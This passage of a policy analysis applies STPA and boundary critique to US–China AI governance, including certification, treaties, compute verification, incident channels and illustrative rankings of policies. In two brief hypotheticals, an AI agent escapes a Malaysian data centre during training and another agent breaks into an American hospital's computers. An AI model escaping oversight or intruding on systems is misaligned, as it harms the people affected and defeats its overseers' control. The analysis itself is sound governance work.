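STPA gives little guidance on controllers of equal rank. *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, added steps for finding hazards that arise when controllers depend on each other's decisions. Johnson tried the method on plans to fly drones in the same airspace as crewed aircraft, and on a 2003 friendly-fire accident in Iraq involving a Patriot missile. In both cases, Johnson found causes or recommendations that the official analyses had missed.

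The method checks for nine elements of coordination, including shared goals, communication, common understanding and a way to make joint decisions. The United States and China have some of these.

The Chinese and American governments share a few goals. China's commerce ministry has said it wants to keep malicious code away from groups that could attack critical infrastructure, and American officials want the same. But the two governments disagree about who should have the best chips, so an analyst should assess coordination separately for each loss.

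Communication is easier to set up than coordination, but Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that the two are not the same. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to talk even though the two militaries had a phone line and had agreed in 2015 on how to use it in a crisis.

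Governments can lack a common understanding even when they use the same words. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments claimed to have achieved stability. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their statements and found that the two governments meant different things by "stability".

Governments' decisions also have to be safe in combination. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab have each built a model that could help someone make a virus. Each government decides whether to hold back its own lab's model and whether to warn the other government. These four yes-or-no decisions have 16 possible combinations. In an STPA of the American branch alone, holding back the American model would count as safe. But if China publishes its model's weights anyway, people everywhere can still get the same help.

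Timing can also create hazards. Washington might lift its hold before Beijing starts its own, perhaps because each expected the other to go first. Kopeikin and colleagues' procedure checks for such cases by comparing when each controller starts and ends an action.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) also looks for gaps and overlaps in authority. Alibaba's reported training in Southeast Asia could produce a gap. If one of its agents broke out of a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian government would have authority over the building, Beijing over the company and Washington over exports of the chips. Each might assume that another was watching the training. Sales of H200 chips to China involve an overlap, because Washington and Beijing can each block them for reasons unrelated to the other's.

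### How certification would reach DeepSeek

The most detailed proposal for a body above states is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It calls for states to create an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries' oversight systems, not labs. The model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well each country supervises its airlines. ICAO can't ground a plane, but the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. China also relies on these standards when it decides whether to accept foreign pilots' licences.

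Suppose the IAIO adopted a standard requiring labs to test models for biological misuse before publishing their weights. The standard would reach DeepSeek in five steps.

1. China joins the system and writes the standard into its own law.
2. A Chinese regulator orders DeepSeek to run the tests.
3. DeepSeek runs them, reports the results to the regulator and holds back a model that fails.
4. IAIO auditors check that Chinese law matches the standard and that the regulator can and does enforce it.
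5. If China fails the audit, it loses its certificate. Other members then ban imports of products that depend on Chinese AI and stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to China.

The first, second and fourth steps require Beijing's consent. The third requires DeepSeek's agreement, though Beijing could punish a refusal. Only the fifth can happen against Beijing's wishes, and it puts pressure on Beijing without giving anyone else authority over DeepSeek.

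Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that China joins and passes the law, an 80% chance that its regulator then enforces it and a 90% chance that DeepSeek complies. The chance that the standard reaches DeepSeek's models would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. Perfect enforcement and compliance would raise this only to 50%, so at these odds negotiators would gain most by persuading China to join and pass the law.

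Other governments would learn about DeepSeek's tests only second-hand. Trager and colleagues have domestic regulators deal with labs so that countries with leading labs don't have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. This could make the scheme more acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. It would also let a regulator protect its national champion by writing a flattering report, which the auditors would have to recognize as biased.

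The proposal by Trager and colleagues would cover more of DeepSeek's work than the EU's rules do. It would require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. DeepSeek's V3 exceeded the training limit but fell well short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. AI that a state builds directly for its military or intelligence services would be exempt.

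It is harder to say whether the trade penalties would change Beijing's policy. DeepSeek gives its weights away, so an import ban would cost it little, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The pressure would come from other exporters. A Chinese carmaker that used an uncertified model in its cars could lose its European customers, and might then lobby Beijing to meet the standard. The ban would also cost European buyers money. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening to stop them would add less pressure than Washington might hope. An offer to resume sales in return for certification might work better.

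One refinement would make each member's certificate depend on whether it enforces the penalties. A government that enforced them leniently against China would then risk losing its own certificate. However, if one large market left, others could follow.

Trager and colleagues think a small group of countries could set up the scheme without a treaty. If that group left China out, its members could still restrict trade, but DeepSeek would be under no more foreign control than it is now. Getting all the major powers to join would also be harder than it was for aviation, because their interests in AI diverge more.

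### A treaty, a halt and a threat

Certification is meant to raise standards while development continues, but other proposals focus on stopping it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten recommend a conditional treaty that would let labs train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, with audits of the models and of the labs' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would run the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

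This would put the institutes above the labs in the diagram, a much stronger position than they have today. CAISI cannot order OpenAI to stop training, and it has no authority over DeepSeek. The treaty would require Beijing to accept a pause on a Chinese lab on the advice of a network that included Americans, and Washington to accept the same for American labs, possibly on Chinese advice.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, want to halt the most advanced AI development without waiting for an audit to find problems. Their proposed *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of smaller ones. Any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would have forbidden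 DeepSeek's V3, which was trained on 2,048 chips with more than three times the permitted number of operations and was already behind the frontier when the proposal appeared.

Inspectors have a simpler task under a halt than in an audit, because they don't have to judge whether a model is safe. But a fixed limit on computing power gets weaker as researchers learn to do more with the same amount. The proposal therefore also restricts some AI research, which is much harder to observe than a data centre.

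*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM) and compares it to nuclear deterrence. Each state holds back because it expects the others to stop any such bid.

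MAIM is the only one of these schemes in which the United States could act on a Chinese project without China's consent. It works as a deterrent only if China knows what would provoke an attack. From outside, a run to train an ordinary chatbot may look much like an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state with a wrong process model could attack a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one. Deterrence also does little about the losses that DeepSeek could cause now, because no government is likely to bomb a data centre over its owner's plan to publish weights that could help a criminal.

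### What inspectors could check

An agreement that limits training needs a way to detect secret training. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The lab would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to check the record.

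Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of a lab's chips holds evidence of undeclared training, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips hold such evidence, inspectors who sample 300 have a 95% chance of finding it. If only 0.1% do, they need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance.

The formula covers only chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires someone to track chips from the factory to keep states from building up a secret stock. The nearly three million chip components that reached Huawei through a front company show how hard this tracking is, even when the manufacturer has strong legal reasons to be careful.

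| Proposal | What other states would have to verify | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Whether a regulator enforces the standard on its own labs | International bodies audit states on aviation, shipping and money laundering; none certifies AI oversight |
| Conditional treaty | Whether labs declare every large run, and how dangerous their unreleased models are | Safety institutes test published models and some that labs volunteer |
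| Halt above a compute limit | That no one is running large-scale training in secret | Satellites can spot large data centres; no system of chip inspection exists between rival states |
| Deterrence by sabotage | How close a rival's project is to superintelligence | Espionage, whose accuracy outsiders can't judge |

Governments can check published weights fairly well, but most of these schemes depend on knowing what a lab is doing before it publishes. Western governments have no agreed way to find this out about Chinese labs.

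### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Existing arrangements are more modest than any of these proposals. Trump hosted Xi in Washington in late September 2026, and each government then published its own account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on 25 September, and the Chinese statements followed on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

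The White House and Chinese government accounts match on the main points. The two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

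Reports differ on whether the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI. No guardrails appear in either government's passage on AI or in the Associated Press account in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An analyst should leave the guardrails out of the diagram until one of the governments publishes a text.

According to the same account, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. They already had one understanding about AI in military decisions from Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a shared safety constraint in STAMP's terms, but neither side can check that the other follows it.

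Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a larger agenda in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he told an audience at the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither topic, so both remain American hopes until Beijing confirms them.

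As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange, and it is unclear whether it took place by the end of the month. Trump and Xi had also agreed to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, scheduled for 18 and 19 November, but it is unclear whether they advanced the AI arrangements there. The dialogue therefore belongs in the diagram as an agreement between the two governments with no confirmed results.

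### How far a warning would travel

The incident channel would give each government feedback it now lacks about the other's labs. Nobody has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what the other side should do after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

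Research on drone teams suggests two problems to avoid when linking governments. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied Johnson's method to a Norwegian course for operators. Trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, and frequent alerts sometimes made them miss important ones. Beijing could likewise read an American warning as a demand, and if very minor incidents trigger alerts, officials on both sides may stop paying attention to them.

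Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Exchanging test messages and discussing minor incidents would help staff on each side learn what the other means by "serious".

Governments can also use a shared channel to pass on only what they know. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese lab breaks into an American hospital's computers during training. The lab has to notice and tell a Chinese ministry, the ministry has to tell the US government, and the US government has to warn the hospital. China's strict reporting deadlines apply to incidents on a company's own network, so the lab might have no duty to report a break-in elsewhere.

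The American branch has a similar weakness. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and as many as 54 of those days may have passed before the company's security team recorded the incident. If so, even an instant hotline between governments could have saved only the other 29. California requires incident reports to be sent to the state, and someone there would have to pass them to the federal government before Washington could warn Beijing.

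The global model therefore also depends on domestic rules. The United States can't promptly warn China until it requires American labs to search their own records and report what they find to a federal agency.

### Wider bodies and China's place in them

Governments other than those of the United States and China have set up their own forums. The closest to a technical authority is the network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. Its founding members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. It dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025. The network can't give orders to labs or to its members, but the members compare testing methods and run joint tests, which helps them reach a shared understanding of what test results mean.

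China takes part in the UN's work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes evidence on non-military AI without telling governments what to do. The Assembly approved its members, two of whom are Chinese, in February 2026, and the United States voted against. The dialogue is open to every UN member, but the Assembly gave it no power over labs.

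In July 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn as a way to coordinate AI rules. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

The Trump administration, by contrast, has told the UN that it rejects centralized control of AI by international bodies. This makes a superior over both states unlikely while Trump is in office, whatever China wants. Xi's support for coordination does not imply consent to inspections, since Beijing could host an organization in Shanghai without letting anyone audit DeepSeek. Of the two links, both leaders have accepted only coordination between equals.

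| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | China's place | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Agreed in September; November exchange unconfirmed | Equal party | Coordination |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed; staffing and threshold not public | Equal party | Feedback |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | The two sides agreed to sign it | Equal party | Feedback, with some coordination |
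| Statement on human control of nuclear decisions | Made in 2024; no way to verify it | Equal party | Coordination |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | Not a founding member | Coordination; feedback from joint tests |
| UN scientific panel | Members approved in February 2026 | Two of 40 experts | Feedback |
| UN Global Dialogue | A yearly forum | UN member | Coordination |
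| International AI Organization | Proposal only | Would have to join | Control over states, through trade penalties |

No existing arrangement is a control link. The first seven may change what governments know or intend, but none lets anyone outside China order DeepSeek to test a model.

### Missing links and imaginary ones

The best reason to draw the global model is that its gaps are easy to see. Suppose the loss is a deadly virus engineered with the help of a Chinese open-weight model. A national diagram for an American official includes DNA suppliers, hospitals and domestic labs, and the official may spend years improving them. The global diagram also includes the Chinese commerce ministry, which has started to register technology exports, but it shows no link between the ministry and Washington, so the official can ask who should provide one.

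The diagram would also be useful in a crisis. Mylius points out that control structures help decision-makers who don't know a system well to reach a shared understanding of it, especially when they have to decide quickly. If a Chinese model began spreading malware, an American cabinet secretary would need to know within minutes who in Beijing could stop it.

But a global model can create false confidence. Engineers often use STPA to design systems that have not been built yet, so it allows analysts to draw channels that will exist only in the future. A government might spend less on hospital defences because its diagram includes an International AI Organization that does not exist yet. Its process model would then be flawed, and Carlucci and colleagues note that many loss scenarios start with a controller's flawed or incomplete process model.

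Another objection is the size of such a model. Pennington and colleagues recorded 54 hours of modelling for a single case, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a piloted one. A model of two governments, their ministries and a dozen labs would take far longer, and much of the information about the Chinese side is secret. An analyst can keep the work manageable by tracing one loss at a time and leaving out controllers that are irrelevant to it.

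The analyst can also manage the danger of imaginary controllers by keeping two versions of the diagram. The first includes only links that operate today, each with a date and supporting evidence. The second adds the links that negotiators hope to create. Hospitals and cyber agencies should plan from the first. A link should move to the first diagram only after it has worked at least once. For the US–China incident channel, this means that one government has sent a warning and the other has acted on it.

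## Comparing the placements on one policy decision and combining them

An analyst can draw all three placements correctly and still have to tell a minister what to do first. The answer can depend on which diagram the analyst uses. Suppose the US government wants to reduce harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks and has the staff and political support for one new measure next year. It has three candidates:

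- a domestic rule that makes American labs test models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and hold back any that fail;
- shielding that keeps foreign models out of hospitals, power companies and other sensitive systems;
- an agreement with China under which both governments make their labs run such tests before publishing a model.

The numbers in this comparison are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Without a new policy, the expected loss is 100 units a year, 60 from American labs' models and 40 from foreign ones. The rule prevents 18 of the 60 units, and shielding prevents 10 of the 40. The agreement, if both governments keep it, prevents 20 of the 40 directly. It also prevents 6 of the 60, because American labs test more carefully when they are under less race pressure.

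### Three rankings of the same measures

An analyst who treats foreign labs as a disturbance takes their releases as given. This analyst ranks the rule first because it saves 18 units, while shielding saves 10. The ranking omits the agreement because the diagram includes no one who could sign for China, and a minister who saw only the ranking would not know that an option was missing.

When the model includes foreign labs as competitors, the analyst also asks where users go once the rule takes effect. Some attackers whom an American lab turns away will switch to a Chinese model, and so will some businesses that don't want to wait for a delayed American one. If this leakage adds 6 units to the harm from foreign models, the rule prevents only 12 units of harm overall, though it still narrowly beats shielding. The agreement is still missing from the ranking because this diagram leaves out the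 Chinese government too.

A global model includes the Chinese government, so the analyst can put a value on the agreement. If *p* is the chance that both governments sign and keep it, the agreement is worth 26*p*. It beats the rule when

26p > 12, or p > 0.46.

An analyst who forgot about leakage would compare 26*p* with 18 and recommend the agreement only above 0.69.

| Measure | Disturbance model | Competitor model | Global model |
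|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rule | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Shielding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement with China | Not in the model | Not in the model | 26*p* |

The illustrative probabilities used above for international certification multiply to 0.36, which makes the agreement worth about 9 units and puts it last, behind even shielding. If the product were 0.5, the agreement would be worth 13 units and come first.

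Nobody can estimate *p* precisely enough to tell 0.45 from 0.47, but officials who disagree about China can use the threshold to debate a specific question, whether an agreement has about an even chance of holding. That depends partly on how Beijing interprets the offer. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. If Chinese officials believe this too, they may see a proposal for joint testing as a rival's attempt to slow them down.

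### What would change the ranking

The amount of leakage and the share of harm that comes through foreign labs are especially uncertain inputs. In the last two rows below, each measure still prevents the same fraction of the harm it acts on, and a third of what the rule prevents still leaks.

| Case | Rule | Shielding | Agreement | Better measure at home | *p* at which the agreement comes first |
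|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 12 | 10 | 26*p* | Rule | 0.46 |
| No leakage | 18 | 10 | 26*p* | Rule | 0.69 |
| Leakage of 10 units | 8 | 10 | 26*p* | Shielding | 0.38 |
| 20 of the 100 units through foreign labs | 16 | 5 | 18*p* | Rule | 0.89 |
| 60 of the 100 units through foreign labs | 8 | 15 | 34*p* | Shielding | 0.44 |

Shielding becomes better than the rule if leakage exceeds 8 units or if the harm through foreign labs rises above about 44 units, a small change from 40. An analyst who ignored leakage would keep recommending the rule until that harm reached about 55 units. Between 44 and 55, this analyst and one who counted leakage would give opposite advice about domestic policy, even if they used the same data on harm and agreed about China.

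Officials could learn more about leakage than about *p*. For example, OpenRouter's weekly figures would show whether American companies move to Chinese models after a rule takes effect, but not whether an attacker downloads the weights and runs them privately.

For most governments, nearly all the harm comes through foreign labs. If 95 of Australia's 100 units of harm came through them, a domestic rule would prevent about 1 unit, shielding would prevent about 24, and an agreement among the labs' home states would prevent 48*p*. An Australian analyst who left other governments out of the model could recommend almost nothing except shielding. Australia's planned regulator for foreign labs is an attempt to add another option.

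### When a government can do both

A government can pursue both a rule and an agreement. If both take effect and both governments keep the agreement, adding the savings gives 12 + 26, or 38 units. The total could be as high as 44 if Chinese labs had to run the same tests, because users would then have less reason to switch and the leakage might stop. It could be as low as 32, because a legal duty to finish tests already removes some of the race pressure that the agreement would relieve. Even 32 is more than either measure saves alone. The thresholds for *p* therefore matter only when a government has to choose between the two, for example because it is short of legislative time or of officials who understand the technology well enough to negotiate.

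Sometimes the domestic rule has to come before the agreement. American labs give the US government access to models before release voluntarily, so the government could not promise China that every American lab will test its models. Without a domestic law, the US could not keep the agreement, so the agreement would be worth nothing. The government then has to compare the rule alone, valued at 12, with the rule followed by an attempt at an agreement, valued at roughly 12 + 26*p*. Even a small *p* makes the attempt worthwhile if the drawbacks of negotiating are small.

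In other cases, the rule does no good without the agreement because leakage offsets everything it prevents. In the example, that would take 18 units of leakage. This is most likely when a rule forbids something that foreign labs give away. If Congress banned American labs from publishing open weights above a certain capability, and Chinese labs published equivalent weights a few weeks later, attackers would lose very little. A duty to report incidents is less likely to cause this much leakage because it gives users hardly any reason to switch to foreign models.

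Legislators may also refuse to bind American labs until China binds its own, even when leakage is small. They could pass a modest testing duty now and include a stricter one that starts when an agreement takes effect.

### How governments have placed DeepSeek

Few governments have published a diagram of AI oversight, but each response to DeepSeek presupposes some answer to where the company belongs.

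| Response | Placement it presupposes | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on official use in Taiwan, Australia, Czechia and the US | Disturbance | At home |
| CAISI's tests of published weights | Disturbance; competitor when CAISI estimates the lag | At home |
| Italy's data protection order | Controlled process on paper, disturbance in effect | At home |
| South Korea's privacy demands | Controlled process, for the hosted app only | At home |
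| US pressure on states to relax AI laws | Competitor | At home |
| American labs' defences against distillation | Competitor | At home |
| US controls on chips and rented computing | Competitor | Between states, without China's consent |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Controlled process under Beijing | Between states, with China's consent |

Six of the eight responses operate domestically. Officials may have chosen domestic measures because they are faster, so the pattern doesn't show that they had the wrong diagram in mind. Taiwan's ban took less than two weeks, while Washington and Beijing needed twenty months to agree on an incident channel.

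The US government has used all three placements within a few months. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) mentions the federal ban, the chip restrictions, the accusations of distillation and the American proposal for incident warnings in one short report. On 21 July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the two countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Three days later, DHS ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek. The new rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

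AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview the next day in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew on all three placements. He said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, which describes a disturbance. He called the American labs' lead the best defence against those models, which treats the Chinese labs as competitors. He also said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This assumes that each government can make promises about what happens under its authority.

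The procedure for choosing a placement would have shown that the claim about the lead was incomplete. A lead protects a hospital only if someone uses the time to find and repair flaws. The military agreement concerns armed forces and adds no link to DeepSeek. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement. That is easier to believe of a promise that requires little of either side than of an agreement on testing, which might delay releases by labs on both sides.

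A government can reasonably use different placements for different purposes, but a measure it chose using one diagram may damage something shown only in another. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs to test the thaw between the United States and China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes still unresolved after the meeting.

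In the worked example, a measure that lowers *p* loses 26 units multiplied by the size of the fall. Shielding that saves 10 units is therefore worth having unless it lowers *p* by more than 0.38. But if banning one lab from federal computers saves only 1 unit, a fall of 0.04 would cancel the benefit. The actual ban did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting a month after it became public, but nobody outside the talks knows whether they would have agreed on more without it.

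The September summit shows why *p* is hard to infer from such meetings. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups for keeping disputes from escalating. Working groups can make a later agreement more likely without preventing any harm themselves.

### A procedure for combining the placements

An analyst who needs more than one placement can build the model one loss at a time:

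1. Write down a loss, the route by which the foreign lab contributes to it, and the period in which the reader can act.
2. Give the lab the role that fits this combination. If different losses call for different roles, draw the lab more than once.
3. Mark every link as existing, partial or proposed.
4. Name an event that would force a redraw, and the person who will watch for it.

The choice depends on the planning period because agreements take time to negotiate. Suppose the rule starts at once, while the agreement takes two years. Over five years the rule saves 60 units and the agreement 78*p*, so the agreement saves more only if *p* is above 0.77. Over twenty years the threshold falls to 0.51. A hospital manager preparing for next winter can't wait for a treaty and should treat DeepSeek as a disturbance, while a diplomat planning for the next decade should place it under the Chinese government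 in the model.

DeepSeek can also have two roles in the same year, as a disturbance for a hospital that attackers might target with its model and as a competitor for OpenAI. The analyst can draw it twice as long as they count each harm once. The 6 units due to race pressure count toward the American labs' 60, because an American model causes the harm. The 6 units of leakage count toward the foreign labs' 40. Counting the race-pressure units under DeepSeek as well would make the agreement look better than it is.

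A link is *existing* if it has already worked for the loss in question. It is *partial* if it operates but the controller still lacks one of the four conditions for control. China's export registration is partial, for example, because it gives the commerce ministry little feedback about a model's hazards. The US–China incident channel is still *proposed*, because neither government has reported using it.

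A hospital that plans using only the existing links in effect sets *p* to zero. The State Department needs the proposed links as well, because its diplomats would have to establish them.

For DeepSeek, an American analyst might fill in the model like this:

| Loss and period | DeepSeek's role | Main links | Event that forces a redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' prompts reach Beijing, this year | Disturbance | Blocks on agency networks: existing. Detection inside other companies' products: partial | An agency finds DeepSeek in a product it had cleared |
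| An attack shuts down a hospital, next two years | Disturbance | Repairs and backups: existing. Warning from Beijing: proposed | The incident channel carries its first warning |
| A US lab skips tests, at each release | Competitor | DeepSeek's releases and prices: existing. Government checks on lead estimates: partial | A US lab announces that it has lowered a safeguard because of a foreign model |
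| Many people die from an engineered virus, next ten years | Controlled process under Beijing | China's export registration: partial. A shared testing standard: proposed | China ends automatic licences for open weights |

The events in the last column need to be visible outside the lab. A private decision in Hangzhou to cut testing would matter more than most of them, but an American analyst might never learn of it. Scheduled meetings also give the analyst a date to check the proposed links. For example, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

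### Signs of a bad model

A model should be redrawn if something it treats as an outside disturbance reacts to what the government does. To check, the analyst can list recent measures and what the lab, its users and its home state did after each one. Beijing's threat to respond to the DeepSeek ban, reported by Zhang, is weaker evidence of a reaction than an act, such as Chinese labs' move to rented computers after the chip controls. If the list shows a reaction, the analyst should either estimate how much of the prevented harm will return or move the lab inside the model's boundary.

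Officials can also cite a foreign competitor only to excuse inaction, mentioning DeepSeek whenever someone proposes a domestic rule but never estimating the leakage or suggesting a way to relieve the race pressure. A reviewer can ask them how much leakage would make the rule pointless and what evidence there is that leakage would be that high. The reviewer can also ask whether they would support the rule if China adopted the same one. If they would not, their real objection is something other than competition with China.

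A controller has to observe the process it controls, so for each downward arrow the reviewer can ask what the controller last learned about the process, and when. Italy's data protection authority would have had no good answer about the data DeepSeek already held. The same question applies to domestic agencies. If an agency has missed DeepSeek inside a third-party product, which is the tracking problem Udinmwen raised, it will report to DHS that it has complied.

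The hardest fault to see is a boundary that suits the person who drew it, because the diagram can be accurate in everything it includes. A lab that opposes a testing law could include Chinese labs as competitors but leave out the Chinese government, so that nobody asks about an agreement with it. A regulator could leave out every foreign model so that its officials can't be blamed for failing to control those models.

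### Asking whom the boundary serves

Drawing the boundary is among the first steps in managing any risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places it in the planning stage. That stage determines which impacts get the most attention, whom the analysts consult and how they measure success. The choice of boundary may therefore settle much of the argument before anyone discusses the results.

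In the 1980s, the systems theorist Werner Ulrich developed a method for examining such choices, which he called *boundary critique*. Ulrich (2022) describes researchers' boundaries as partial in two senses: they include only part of what could matter, and they serve some people better than others. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, explain how the first leads to the second. Every boundary has to leave things out, and once people act on it, some of them are worse off because of what it omits.

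Their method consists of twelve questions in four groups. The groups cover whom the system is meant to benefit, who controls it, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for people affected by the system but not involved in it. The analyst answers each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be.

One question is which conditions of success lie outside the decision-maker's control. For the US government, DeepSeek's decision to publish weights is currently one of them. People will disagree about whether it should be. Some will say that Washington should have no influence over what a company in Hangzhou publishes, and others that some government should be able to stop a release that could help someone make a virus. An analyst who accepts the second view can compare the current situation with the desired one and list the differences as proposed links.

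Another question is who represents people whom the system harms without involving them. Ulrich and Reynolds worked on a project in Guyana with the Makushi, an indigenous people affected by land-use projects in which they had no direct part. Someone in Kenya who uses American and Chinese AI models is in a similar position with respect to a diagram of American AI oversight.

Including people outside the United States can change the numbers, depending on which of them the analyst counts. Suppose the rest of the world suffers as much harm as the United States, with the same pattern of leakage. Counting all of that harm doubles the value of the rule to 24 and of the agreement to 52*p*, but leaves shielding at 10 because American shielding protects only Americans. The agreement still ranks first when *p* is above 0.46.

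An analyst could make either policy look better by counting only some foreign victims, and could still say truthfully that they had considered people in other countries. An analyst who favoured the agreement could count only the foreign victims of Chinese models. Leakage abroad would then count against the rule, but the benefit of safer American models abroad would not count in its favour. The rule would save only 6 units, and the agreement would come first whenever *p* was above 0.22. An analyst who favoured the rule could count only the foreign victims of American models, which would raise the threshold to 0.94.

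According to Ulrich and Reynolds, boundary critique is meant to bring boundary judgements into the open. It does not tell the analyst which boundary is correct, and they warn against using its questions to fix the answers. They also argue that nobody can test a map simply by comparing it with the situation, because any description of the situation already selects some facts over others. But people can compare two maps and ask why they differ, which is a good reason to draw all three placements even when one seems obviously right. This won't satisfy a minister who has to decide quickly, but the analyst can at least tell the minister which omissions would change the advice.

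*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) uses *misabstraction* to mean a representation that leaves out something critical and causes trouble when people use it. The paper studies a Dutch employment service that invited bids for a system to match jobseekers with work. The bid documents covered privacy and security in detail but did not mention discrimination law or give jobseekers a way to complain about the system. A supplier could have met every written requirement and still delivered a system that discriminated.

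Their check covers the level at which the omission occurs, what is missing, how the designers' picture then differs from conditions where the design is used, what the design can't do as a result, and what harm could follow. For a ban on DeepSeek, the omission is at the level of institutions, and what is missing is the Chinese government. Officials drafting the order would picture a supplier and its customers, while the Chinese government would see a move in a wider negotiation. The order would have no step for consulting diplomats, which could harm that negotiation.

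A reviewer can also look at who helped draw the map. In the Dutch welfare study, de Troya and colleagues had six people each mark up a copy of the same draft. City staff added the political bodies above the program. Staff from civil society groups added places where a citizen could complain, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. The ombudsmen's staff added the least, and one of them observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. Six people are too few to show what such groups usually notice, but these additions closely reflected their jobs.

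For frontier AI, the equivalent group might include a hospital's security manager, an export control official, a diplomat, an engineer from a domestic lab and someone from a third country. Even two American departments might draw different maps. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on chip restrictions, then played them down after Shenzhen. If Treasury and Commerce each placed DeepSeek on a map before agreeing on a measure, a reviewer could see whether they disagreed about the facts, the goal or the boundary.
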